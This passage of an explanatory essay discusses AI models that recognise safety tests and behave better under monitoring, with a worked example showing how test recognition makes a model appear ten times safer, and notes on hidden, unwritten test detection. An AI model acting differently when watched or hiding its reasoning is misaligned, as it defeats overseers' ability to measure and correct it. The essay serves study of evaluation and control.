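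AI models had become harder to test and monitor by late 2026. OpenAI says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. A Chinese news account of the research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that models sometimes perform differently when someone is monitoring them.

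A simple case shows why disclosure cannot solve this. Suppose that a model takes a forbidden action in 2% of ordinary tasks. It recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. The rate in testing would be

0.10 × 2% = 0.2%,

so 1,000 tests would reveal about two forbidden actions instead of 20. Running 100,000 tests would only measure the wrong rate more precisely. The developer could give the regulator every log and answer every question truthfully, and both would still believe that the model was ten times safer than it is.

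Assessors can make tests harder to recognise by using realistic data and tools. They can also study how the model behaves in real use, which is one of the best arguments for working inside a company. But a model may still detect small inconsistencies in a test, and real use may not include the rare situation in which the model would act dangerously. Reading the model's reasoning helps only if the model writes down what it has detected. METR suspected that Claude Opus 4 could have learned to recognise tests without any written reasoning, so a lack of comments about testing would not prove that it had failed to recognise a test.

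A reviewer can rely less on the model's good behaviour. If an agent cannot reach the internet or change important code without a person's approval, a misleading test result is less dangerous. Assessors can test those restrictions by trying to break them, and the result doesn't depend on whether the model would try to do so.
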